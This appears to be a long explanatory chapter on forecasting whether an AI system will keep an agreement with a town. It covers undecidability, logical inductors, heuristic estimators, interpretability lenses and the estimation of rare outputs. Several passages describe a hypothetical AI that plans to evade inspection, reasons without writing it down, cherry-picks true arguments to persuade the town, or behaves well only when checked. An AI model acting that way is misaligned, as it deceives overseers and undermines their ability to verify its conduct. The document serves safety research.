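*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that people need to predict particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that the same reasoning would show that nobody can check whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators.

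CSER also doubts that a very capable AI has to run arbitrary programs, since its designers could build it not to. This seems right, but it helps only if the designers build it that way and the town can verify that they did. CSER adds that a program can be predictable in principle and still be too complex to predict in practice.

The undecidability argument has a more basic weakness for Keep(n), because S has to act by a deadline. If S can compute t steps before then, a checker can run S for t steps and see what it does. This works for every program, including the one that drains the reservoir when T stops, since that program won't have drained it if T is still running at the deadline.

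The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation required. A version of Turing's argument with a time limit shows that no checker can answer such questions about every program in far fewer than t steps. A forecaster with a slower computer than S therefore has no shortcut that works for every program, but they only need one that works for S. Undecidability matters for claims without a deadline, such as "S keeps the agreement in every possible situation", but it rules out only a method that works for all programs.

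Research on very small programs shows how much people can prove about individual cases. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and its number of states is a rough measure of how complicated it is. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops when it starts on a blank tape, which is enough to cover every machine with five states and two symbols. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state result. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues still cited about 40 unresolved five-state machines.

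The researchers settled all but 13 of the machines with a series of programs that could each handle a large family, then wrote individual proofs for the rest. One of those 13 machines enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take over 10²⁶ years to reach that loop, so the researchers had to reason about the machine's rules to prove that it never stops.

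This is only weak evidence that anyone could do the same for S, which would be vastly larger. Some six-state machines were still unresolved in 2025. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but the axioms cannot prove that it does. A given set of axioms may therefore be too weak to settle a question about one program, although this never happens when the question has a deadline.

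Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless suspect that even a single, highly intelligent system may be unpredictable. They argue that no such system can know for certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. They conclude that no simple method can predict its decisions, because the system could use that method on itself and skip the weighing.

The conclusion is too strong for Keep(n). A vegetarian who has not yet chosen from a menu can be quite sure of not ordering the steak, and an S that filters out forbidden plans before comparing the rest can be just as sure that it will comply. The argument also concerns certainty, while the town wants a probability. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

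### When the code is a neural network

If S is a neural network, its code consists of a fairly short program and a huge collection of numbers called weights. Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its weights, and applies a simple fixed function to the results. Training sets the weights, so no programmer chose them individually. Someone who has the program and the weights can run S, and Keep(7) follows from them as it would from any other code. But the weights have no labels such as "agreement" or "water level", and a reader can't turn to a particular line to check for a filter that discards forbidden plans.

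Part of the difficulty is that networks seem to store far more concepts than they have dimensions. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space, and these directions overlap. Levine describes five concepts in a plane, with neighbouring directions 72° apart. When two neighbours are active together, measuring one gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the other adds to the reading. Real networks have thousands of dimensions and apparently millions of concepts, and researchers have to infer the directions from the network's activity.

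A problem like the one with models M and N also arises in training. Several algorithms can fit the same training data equally well, and the training process doesn't show which one the network has learned. Two networks with equally low training error can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers can nevertheless read some of what a network is doing. The Jacobian lens, developed at the AI company Anthropic, translates activity at an intermediate layer of a network into words, using the average effect that small changes there have later in the calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version, the J++ lens. Some of the measurements in the original average are very noisy, so they group similar patterns of activity, fit a separate translation to each group, and largely discard the groups that give poor results. In their tests, the new lens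 more reliably found the intermediate quantities a model used in its reasoning. They describe the work as preliminary.

A tool like this might show the town that the concept "inspection" is active while S considers a drought. That would be useful, but S could be planning either to pass an inspection or to avoid one. The signal might also only be correlated with the concept. To check that S uses it, researchers would have to alter that part of the activity and see whether S's behaviour changes. A reading that shows nothing suspicious is even weaker evidence, because the tool may have missed something.

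Researchers are not close to reading a large network completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to fully understand networks to work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

People can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. If S can do the same, it could work out a way around the agreement without writing any of it down.

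## How a logical inductor sets its probabilities

A forecaster with S's code and record still needs a probability for Keep(7), and a way to revise it as they work through more of the code. Probability theory has rules for revising a probability after a new observation, but none for revising it after more thinking. In slides for a 2016 talk, Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claim that the tenth digit of the square root of 10 is a 7. Someone might sensibly give this claim a probability of 10% after a minute's thought, 1% after a day and 0% with unlimited time, without observing anything new. Logical induction is a theory of how such probabilities should change. It tests them by betting against them, as Dutch book arguments do, but the bettors have limited computing time.

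### Sentences as shares

The theory uses a formal language that can express claims about programs, and each sentence in the language has shares that can be traded. A share of Keep(7) pays one dollar if Keep(7) is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner works in rounds of calculation called days, which can last for any length of time. Each day it posts a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence, and must buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at that price. These prices are its probabilities. We write Pₜ(φ) for the price of sentence φ on day t, so P₁₂(Keep(7)) = 0.70 means the reasoner trades shares of Keep(7) at 70 cents on day 12.

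Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of daily price lists a market if a program can compute it. The reasoner has to write out its prices because the theory separates what it already believes from what it could work out. For example, most people know at once that 1+1 is even, but would have to count the ones in a much longer sum to tell whether it is even.

A deductive process is a program that adds proved statements to a list and never removes any. Dₜ is the finite list it has produced by day t. In the standard example, Dₜ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most t characters. Since a record of S's run on input 7 counts as a proof, either Keep(7) or its negation will eventually join the list. This may happen long after situation 7 is over, and the reasoner needs a good probability for Keep(7) before then.

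### Worlds that nobody has ruled out

The theory uses worlds to value traders' shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day t if it makes everything in Dₜ true and respects the meanings of "not", "and" and "or", so that exactly one of φ and not-φ is true.

A world can be plausible even if it is impossible. Let Break(7) be the sentence "in situation 7, with the agreement in force, S takes the water below 40%". If the 40% rule is the agreement's only term, exactly one of Keep(7) and Break(7) is true. But the two sentences are worded differently, so a world in which both are true remains plausible until the deductive process has worked through the definitions and found the conflict.

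The standard is this loose so that a bounded reasoner can apply it. A program can check whether a finite table of truth values fits a finite list of proved statements, but it has no general way to check whether the table contains a contradiction that only a very long proof would reveal.

### Traders and what it means to exploit a market

A trader is a program that issues an order each day, listing how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. For example, an order to buy three shares of one sentence at 40 cents and sell two shares of another at 30 cents costs $1.20 − $0.60 = $0.60. A trader can sell shares it does not own, and then owes a dollar for each share whose sentence turns out true. Its orders can depend on every price so far, including today's.

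On day t, a trader must also produce its strategy within a number of steps that is polynomial in t, such as t² or 5t³. This limit grows each day, but not exponentially. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the framework does not depend on this choice of limit. A market that only had to resist faster, simpler traders would need less computation but would miss more patterns.

Let Xᵢ be the trader's order on day i, including the cash it pays or receives. In a world W, the trader's holdings after day t are worth W(X₁ + … + Xₜ), which is its cash, plus a dollar for each share it owns that is true in W, minus a dollar for each true share it owes. Now collect all the values that these holdings could have, on every day and in every world plausible on that day:

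{ W(X₁ + … + Xₜ) : t ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day t }.

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, which means that the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed sum, while its possible gains have no limit.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The deductive process produces a proof on day 10. Until then, the shares are worthless in some plausible worlds, so on day 9 the trader might be down $4.50. From day 10 on, every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, and by day 100 the trader is $50 ahead. The trader exploits the market because its possible loss never exceeds $4.50 and its gain keeps growing.

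The trader can also profit from sentences that the deductive process never settles. Suppose it proves "φ or ψ" but can never prove either φ or ψ. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. At least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least $10. If the prices stay there, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

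The unlimited gain only has to be possible. If the price of a sentence falls towards zero although nobody ever refutes it, a trader can buy one share at 50 cents, one at 25 cents, one at 12.5 cents and so on, spending less than a dollar in total on an unlimited number of shares. Worlds in which the sentence is true remain plausible, and in those worlds the trader's wealth has no limit. The trader therefore exploits the market even if no share ever pays out.

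### The criterion

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no polynomial-time trader exploits it relative to that process. Such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe the criterion as a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books. They also state the main theorem, that for every deductive process there is a program that computes a logical inductor.

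A bookie who has calculated one digit of pi can still take ten cents from someone who has not, but the new criterion allows this loss. To exploit the market, the bookie would have to keep winning without limit, using a polynomial-time method. If no such method can pick out the sevens among far-off digits, the market can safely charge ten cents for a bet that any one of them is a seven.

The criterion covers every polynomial-time method of finding mistakes in the prices, because each one is available to some trader. If a method kept finding mistakes forever, a trader could use it to make unlimited money. The properties that Garrabrant and colleagues prove for a logical inductor's prices all follow from this requirement.

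### A trade that makes two prices sum to 1

Suppose Keep(7) costs 70 cents and Break(7) costs 50 cents. A trader sells the reasoner one share of each for $1.20. The amount the trader will owe depends on which sentences are true.

| World | Trader receives | Trader owes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep(7) true, Break(7) false | $1.20 | $1.00 | +$0.20 |
| Keep(7) false, Break(7) true | $1.20 | $1.00 | +$0.20 |
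| Both true | $1.20 | $2.00 | −$0.80 |
| Both false | $1.20 | nothing | +$1.20 |

The last two worlds are impossible, but they stay plausible until the deductive process proves that exactly one of the sentences is true. After that, the trader is certain to be 20 cents ahead.

Suppose the prices stay at 0.70 and 0.50, the trader sells one pair every day, and the proof arrives on day 10. On day 9 the trader has sold nine pairs and could lose $7.20 in the worst plausible world. Once the proof arrives, each pair it has sold is worth 20 cents to it in every plausible world, so it has $200 by day 1,000 and its earnings can grow without limit. A single gain of 20 cents would not be exploitation, but unlimited gains with this limited risk are, so a market whose prices stay there is not a logical inductor.

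The same argument works for any fixed excess over 1. If the prices sum to less than 1, the trader buys instead. At 40 and 45 cents, it pays 85 cents for a pair certain to pay a dollar. The sum also can't keep straying from 1 by, say, five cents and then recovering, because a trader can wait and trade only on the days when it strays. So for any margin, the sum strays beyond it on only a finite number of days, which means it converges to 1.

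A forecaster who faces a new situation every day has a harder problem. On day t they have to price Keep(t) and Break(t), and the proof that exactly one is true may take longer to arrive for each new pair. A trader who sold a pair every day would accumulate unsettled pairs, and its possible loss would have no limit. It can avoid this by holding only one unsettled pair at a time. It sells a pair whose prices sum to 1.20, waits for the proof, keeps the 20 cents, and then looks for another mispriced pair. It never risks more than 80 cents, and if the forecaster keeps mispricing pairs this way forever, the trader's profit grows without limit.

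Garrabrant and colleagues use this trader to prove a general result. Take k sequences of sentences that a polynomial-time program can write down, such that exactly one of the k sentences for each day is provably true. The sum of their prices on that day,

Pₜ(φ¹ₜ) + … + Pₜ(φᵏₜ),

approaches 1 as t grows. This happens even if the proofs come much later than the prices.

The trader doesn't need to know anything about S, and its trades don't determine which of the two prices was wrong. It can't profit from prices of 0.70 and 0.30, or from prices of 0.10 and 0.90. Other traders, with information about S, have to determine which of these pairs is more accurate.

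### Defensive forecasting

The reasoner has to find prices that none of infinitely many traders can exploit, and it doesn't know which traders are right. An older technique, defensive forecasting, solves a smaller version of this problem, in which someone forecasts one event at a time. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, credit the technique to Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005). A defensive forecaster chooses each forecast to correct past errors, without modeling what it is forecasting.

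Suppose someone forecasts S's compliance in a series of situations and learns the result after each one. They want their average forecast to match the share of situations in which S complied. They keep a running total of result minus forecast, counting compliance as 1 and breach as 0. They forecast 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. The total starts at zero, so the first forecast is 0, and each later forecast repeats the previous result. After 100 situations, the average forecast is within 0.01 of the true share, whatever S did.

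The rule passes the test it was built for, even though it has learned nothing about S. Perdomo and Recht stress that such a guarantee covers the past record, and that expecting the future to resemble the past is a separate assumption.

More demanding tests check for several kinds of error at once. The forecaster combines its past errors into a function E(p), where p is the next forecast. We can think of E(p) as the number of shares a bettor who had noticed those errors would want to buy at price p.

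- If E(1) is zero or more, the forecast is 1. The bettor can't profit by paying a full dollar for a share.
- If E(0) is zero or less, the forecast is 0. The bettor can't profit by selling shares for nothing.
- Otherwise the bettor would buy at 0 and sell at 1. If E is continuous, it must equal zero at some price in between, and the forecaster finds that price by repeatedly halving the range.

The bettor has no profitable trade at the chosen price. A logical inductor extends this idea to all sentences at once, including those that are settled very late or never.

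### Finding prices at which a trader gains nothing

The method fails if the trader's orders jump as the price changes. Suppose a trader buys one share of Keep(7) at any price below 60 cents and sells one at 60 cents or above, so that it trades at every price. It could gain 41 cents by buying at 59 cents, or 60 cents by selling at 60 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each order to be a continuous function of the prices. A trader can add and multiply prices, take the larger of two numbers, and use a form of division that never divides by anything less than 1. None of these operations can make an order jump in response to a tiny change in price. For example, a trader that buys 10 × (0.60 − p) shares at price p meets the requirement. It buys one share at 50 cents, sells one at 70 cents, and does nothing at 60. The trader in the Keep and Break example has to sell gradually too.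 It might sell nothing while the sum is at most 1.05 and build up to a full pair at 1.10. The same restriction lets the market handle sentences that refer to their own prices.

With many sentences, the reasoner cannot set one price at a time, because an order for Keep(7) may depend on the price of Break(7). Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that they admit is odd, since it adds numbers of shares to prices:

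new price = old price + shares the trader wants to buy, cut off at 0 and 1.

Sales count as negative purchases. The adjustment is continuous and always turns a list of prices between 0 and 1 into a list of prices in the same range, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list unchanged.

At those prices, the trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys shares of it at a price of 1, or sells them at a price of 0. If it were buying at a price below 1, the adjustment would have raised the price, and if it were selling at a price above 0, the adjustment would have lowered it. The trader cannot make money in any world by buying at 1 or selling at 0.

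For example, suppose a trader orders 5 × (1 − K − B) shares each of Keep(7) and Break(7), where K and B are their prices. When K is 0.70 and B is 0.50, it sells one share of each, and the adjustment cuts both prices to 0. At those prices it orders five shares of each, and the adjustment raises both prices to 1. The next adjustment returns them to 0, and they keep alternating between 0 and 1. But any pair of prices that sums to 1 does not change, because the trader then orders nothing. So the theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, but repeating the adjustment may never reach them.

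The algorithm finds its prices by brute force instead. It tries lists of fractions until it finds one at which the trader could gain at most 2⁻ᵗ dollars on day t in any world. The allowance is necessary because the exact prices may not be fractions. The daily allowances add up to ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, so the trader can never gain more than a dollar in total. The program can check each list because only the sentences in the trader's order matter, and there are finitely many ways to make those true or false.

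This step defeats a single trader without any information about which sentences are true.

### Combining all the traders into one

The reasoner must not be exploitable by any polynomial-time trader, so the algorithm merges all such traders into one, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a trading firm. Adding their orders together would not work, because a reckless trader could lose unlimited amounts and cancel out the gains of a trader that had found a real mistake. The firm would then fail to exploit the market even though one of its members could.

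The algorithm solves this problem by making a copy of each trader for each budget of b dollars, and the copy cannot lose more than b. Suppose the budget is $5, the copy's holdings are worth −$3 in one plausible world, and its next order could lose another $4 in that world. The copy has only $2 left there, so the algorithm halves the order. The next day the copy stops trading for good, because the original trader's holdings would have fallen below −$5 in that world. Unsettled bets count against the budget, since each could still lose in some plausible world.

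A $5 budget has no effect on a trader that would never have reached −$5. Every trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses. The algorithm includes a copy of it for every whole-dollar budget, so some copy has a budget large enough not to interfere, and nobody needs to know the right budget in advance.

The algorithm also needs a list of all the polynomial-time traders. No procedure can reliably pick out the programs that run in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and runs the program for only as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list.

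Trader number k joins the firm on day k, and its copy with budget b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. These weights limit the firm's total loss to $2, even if every copy loses its whole budget. Multiplying a trader's unlimited gains by a small fixed weight leaves them unlimited, so if any polynomial-time trader exploits the market, the firm does too.

On day t, the algorithm does the following:

1. It works out a strategy for each of the first t traders and adjusts it for every budget.
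2. It adds the copies together, with their weights, to get the firm's strategy.
3. It searches for prices at which the firm could gain at most 2⁻ᵗ dollars in any world.
4. It posts those prices, which traders can use from then on.

The firm can never gain more than a dollar in total, so it does not exploit the market. Therefore no polynomial-time trader exploits it either, and the prices form a logical inductor.

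A firm with just two traders that start with equal weight can show how prices respond to evidence. On each new Keep(t), the first trader orders shares in proportion to 0.90 − p and the second in proportion to 0.30 − p, so their orders cancel out at a price of 0.60. If S keeps complying and the second trader loses $2, its copies with budgets of $1 and $2 stop trading, which leaves it with a quarter of its original weight. The orders now cancel out at (0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30) / 1.25 = 0.78. The first trader gains no weight by winning, but it can afford larger orders.

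The budgets are the only part of the construction that uses the deductive process directly. A new proof rules out worlds, which changes how much each trader can still lose and therefore which traders can keep trading.

### How this differs from Bayesian updating

A Bayesian forecaster gives each hypothesis in a fixed set a weight, then multiplies that weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to what happened. Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction does this with every hypothesis that a program can express, giving more weight to simpler ones, but no program can carry it out exactly.

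The method assumes logical omniscience. If a hypothesis is a complete version of S's code, a forecaster who can't run the code in time doesn't know whether S's behaviour in situation 3 counts for or against the hypothesis.

A trader can specialize in a single relationship between prices, whereas a hypothesis in Solomonoff's theory has to predict everything the forecaster will observe. Let Filter(7) be the sentence "in situation 7, S discards every plan that violates the terms before it compares the rest". Suppose the deductive process has proved that Filter(7) implies Keep(7), but Filter(7) costs 80 cents and Keep(7) only 70. A trader can sell a share of Filter(7) and buy one of Keep(7), which leaves it with 10 cents. If Filter(7) is true, the trader owes a dollar on Filter(7) and receives a dollar from Keep(7). If Filter(7) is false, it owes nothing. Either way it is at least 10 cents ahead,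 and it doesn't need to estimate how likely the filter is to work.

Traders also respond to the combined prices, whereas a hypothesis's predictions don't depend on the forecaster's overall probabilities. A trader can therefore correct a mistake that arises only from the combination. For example, suppose two sentences can't both be true, and two traders each have sensible views on a different one. The prices that balance their orders might still sum to 1.20, and a third trader could then profit by selling both sentences.

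The set of active traders grows every day, so a pattern that no trader was betting on last week can affect today's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a scientist can invent a theory to explain an old anomaly, whereas a logical inductor "invents" its theories only by working through every possible polynomial-time method.

The algorithm also doesn't use the meaning of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its input as a series of statements such as "#92305 or #19666 is true" and "#8517 is false". Keep(7) would be another numbered sentence, and traders would have to find its connections to the sentences about S's code. The deductive process could also announce observations, such as readings from the town's water meter, and the prices would then reflect both empirical and logical uncertainty.

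A disadvantage is that the reasons for a price are hard to see. A Bayesian can explain a change in probability by pointing to the evidence and to how strongly each hypothesis predicted it, but a logical inductor's price for Keep(7) is just the price that balanced a huge mixture of orders that day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the way it updates its beliefs "is not very transparent".

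### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account of how to manage logical uncertainty". It is impractical partly because the search for prices takes so much computation. If the firm's orders mention 30 sentences, there are about a billion ways to label them true or false, and the algorithm has to check all of them for each list of prices it tries. The researchers give no overall running time, because it depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the fractions.

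A logical inductor can take longer than polynomial time to set its prices, although the traders must run in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that a logical inductor that spends less time on each day's prices will need more days to reach good ones, but they left the size of this trade-off as an open question.

The weights show how slow learning could be. Suppose a trader sells one share each of Keep(7) and its negation every day that their prices sum to $1.20 or more. It takes no risk, so none of its copies ever stops trading. If it is number 20 on the list, its copies have a total weight of about one in a million. The firm can gain at most $1 and its other members can lose at most $2, so this trader could gain up to about $3.1 million without contradicting the proof. At 20 cents a day, that would take almost 16 million days. The real delay could be much shorter, since other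 traders might sell more shares each day, but a useful trader could also be much further down the list than number 20.

There can be no general formula for the delay either. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence was provable. We could then run two searches at once, one for a proof of the sentence and one, using smaller and smaller margins, for a day after the named date when the price was still further than the margin from 1. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below 1, and the second search succeeds once the margin is small enough. This would decide provability for every sentence, which is impossible for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. The argument doesn't rule out a formula for sentences with a deadline,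 such as Keep(7), but it doesn't show how to find one.

The criterion also doesn't limit the errors on any single day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Someone could set every price to 1 for the first 10,000 days, and traders would gain only a limited amount. If the town has to decide on day 9,000 whether to sign, the criterion alone gives it no reason to trust that day's price.

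Early prices can be meaningless even if nobody tampers with them. The algorithm gives a price of 0 to any sentence that the firm's traders have not yet mentioned, so Keep(7) and its negation could both have a price of 0 until a trader mentions one of them.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm with Solomonoff's theory, which is also unusable as it stands. But the theory's basic approach of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in practical machine learning. They suggest that a smaller system might work in a similar way, with a limited subject, a few fast traders and approximate methods for finding stable prices. In 2016 nobody had tested this. Such a system would also need a way to choose what to work on. The original algorithm cannot concentrate on one question, so a town with a week to decide about Keep(7) could not make it focus on Keep(7).

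## Making and testing estimates with limited computing time

The town has S's code, but a week on an ordinary computer is far too little to run a logical inductor. Mathematicians face a similar limit when they guess whether a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, and they often guess well. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) tries to turn the main trick behind those guesses into a general method.

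### Multiplying until someone finds a connection

Suppose a forecaster knows the probability of A and the probability of B, but nothing about how the two are related. Under the presumption of independence, they multiply the two probabilities to estimate the probability of A and B together, then revise the estimate if they notice a connection.

The standard example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)². Near 10,000 this is about 1 in 85, so there should be about 1.2 twin pairs between 10,000 and 10,100.

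The first correction is that a prime x is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers that chance, because a prime x is not a multiple of 3, and this raises the chance that x + 2 is a multiple of 3 from a third to a half. Together the known corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32, which gives 1.6 pairs. There are actually four pairs, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091.

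Christiano and colleagues attribute misses like this to chance. If twin pairs occur independently at this rate, about one in thirteen stretches of 100 numbers will contain four or more.

The same argument can produce a much worse error. The only consecutive primes are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Yet the argument, applied to x and x + 1, predicts infinitely many such pairs with probability 1. That probability allows for chance, but not for the possibility that someone would notice a connection between the two numbers. A forecaster who estimates Keep(7) this way needs a further allowance for whatever they have missed in S's code, and the method does not determine how large it should be.

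### Three estimates for one circuit

A proof checker takes a claim and a proposed proof, and returns "proved", "refuted" or "neither". Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a claim and any number of arguments about it, and always returns a best guess. Additional arguments may change the guess.

They illustrate the problem with a small circuit. It has three inputs, z₁, z₂ and z₃, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 for only two of the eight possible combinations, (1,0,0) and (0,0,1). One way to build it is as follows.

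- D is 1 if z₁ and z₃ differ.
- A is 1 if D is 1 and at least one of z₁ and z₂ is 1.
- B is 1 if D is 1 and at least one of z₂ and z₃ is 1.
- The output is 1 if A and B differ.

Suppose an output of 1 means that S breaks the agreement. The true probability of a breach is 2/8, or 25%. A forecaster who does not try all the inputs gets an estimate that depends on what they have noticed.

| What the forecaster has noticed | Calculation | Estimate |
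| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, so they treat the inputs to every step as independent | 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 | 47% |
| A and B both require D to be 1 | 1/2 × 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 | 19% |
| When D is 1, A and B differ only if z₂ is 0 | 1/2 × 1/2 | 25% |

Christiano and colleagues give the 47% figure for the simplest algorithm. Accounting for the shared step brings the estimate closer to the truth but makes it too low.

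With three inputs it would be quicker to try all eight cases, but with 256 inputs nobody can try all 2²⁵⁶. Random trials don't help if the output is almost never 1. It would take about 2²⁵⁶ trials to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², though for many circuits a short argument is enough.

### True arguments that make an estimate worse

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a heuristic estimator should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, it should respect any proof it receives, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change its estimates. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt sometimes returned probabilities below 0 or above 1.

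They left one attractive property off the list, that a valid argument never moves an estimate away from the truth, because they don't expect any estimator to have it. Suppose three unknown quantities are each +1 or −1, so the best guess for their total is 0. If someone proves that one of them is +1, the best guess rises to 1. But if the other two are −1, the total is −1, and the earlier guess of 0 was closer.

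Over many honest arguments these accidents should even out, but not if someone chooses which arguments to present. S can probably find more true facts about its own code than the town can, and it could show the town only those that favour signing. The town could ask a rival of S to argue the other side, but this works only if the rival is good enough to find the missing arguments.

Heuristic estimators and logical inductors would also treat the argument about twin primes differently. An inductor would raise its price only after learning from experience that arguments of this kind tend to predict well. A heuristic estimator is supposed to recognise the argument straight away.

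### Errors that a fast test could find

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its figures for droughts are usually ten points too high, it should already have lowered them.

Kosoy and Appel (2016) formalize a related idea in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*. They draw problems at random from a known distribution and score an estimator by its average squared error. An estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator does appreciably better.

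Optimality requires more than calibration. Suppose 80% of situations are wet and 20% are droughts, and S complies in 95% of the wet ones and 70% of the droughts. An estimator that always gives compliance a 90% probability is perfectly calibrated, with an average squared error of 0.09. It isn't optimal, because an estimator that checks for drought and gives 95% or 70% accordingly has an error of 0.08. But optimality is judged by average error across situations, so an optimal estimator can still be badly wrong about the one drought the town cares about.

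*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines rationality for an agent that faces a series of decisions, such as whether to sign each season's agreement. Each hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward. A rational agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose recommendations earn the predicted reward. Such an agent learns, for instance, to value a bet on an unpredictable digit at its average payoff.

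However, the town can learn that "sign, and you will have enough water" is false only by signing and going thirsty. If the agreement is a single thirty-year treaty, the town may never get a second test.

### Competing with random sampling

Christiano and colleagues wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a neural network's average output at least as well as someone who runs it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the plan.

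They conjecture that for every type of network there is an estimator that can do as well as sampling in the same computing time, if it is also given a short explanation of the particular network's structure. The estimator has to be "mechanistic", which they admit they cannot fully define. Roughly, it must derive its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that unobserved runs resemble observed ones.

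Suppose the known structure of a program suggests that its average output is 0, but all hundred inputs someone tries give 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those hundred 1s but still assume an average of 0 for the other inputs until it received an explanation for the 1s. This assumption seems unreasonable for an ordinary program, but it makes more sense for an S that may have learned to behave well whenever somebody is checking.

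One of their examples shows how much an explanation could help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and the structure of the network shows that they are independent. Then the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. However, this estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher.

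ARC has since beaten sampling on a real, if artificial, problem. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of neural network, with randomly chosen weights. Their algorithm estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. It starts with a summary of how the inputs vary and calculates how each layer changes that summary. The summary consists of cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with averages, variances and correlations between pairs, then covers relationships among three or more values. Including more cumulants takes more computation and usually gives a more accurate estimate.

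The researchers proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, sampling takes longer than their algorithm by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used a more common kind. In networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

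They also tested rare events, which are closer to what the town needs. They changed the last step of a four-layer network to output 1 if a value exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. The computing budget allowed about 5,695 random runs. Once an event is rarer than 1 in 5,695, sampling on that budget is worse than guessing zero. The algorithm's typical error stayed below 30% of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than that, or about 1 in 570,000. It remained better than every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

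None of this applies to S yet. A random network has no goals, and the algorithm relies on weights that training has not arranged. Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for a trained network would need a record of the training process to separate what training produced from what remains random. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have opened a public contest for better estimators, with prizes of at least $100,000, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The contest also uses random networks, and its organizers describe the trained case as "remarkably hard".

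### The chance of a rare output

If S breaks the agreement in one situation out of a million, the town could watch it comply for years and learn almost nothing about the risk. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes an experiment on this problem with small language models.

The experiments used three models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. Each combination of model and text was tested on 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model ranked first as the next token with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Running each model about 4.3 billion times gave the true probabilities. Each estimation method then got only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have found no case where the model ranked the chosen token first.

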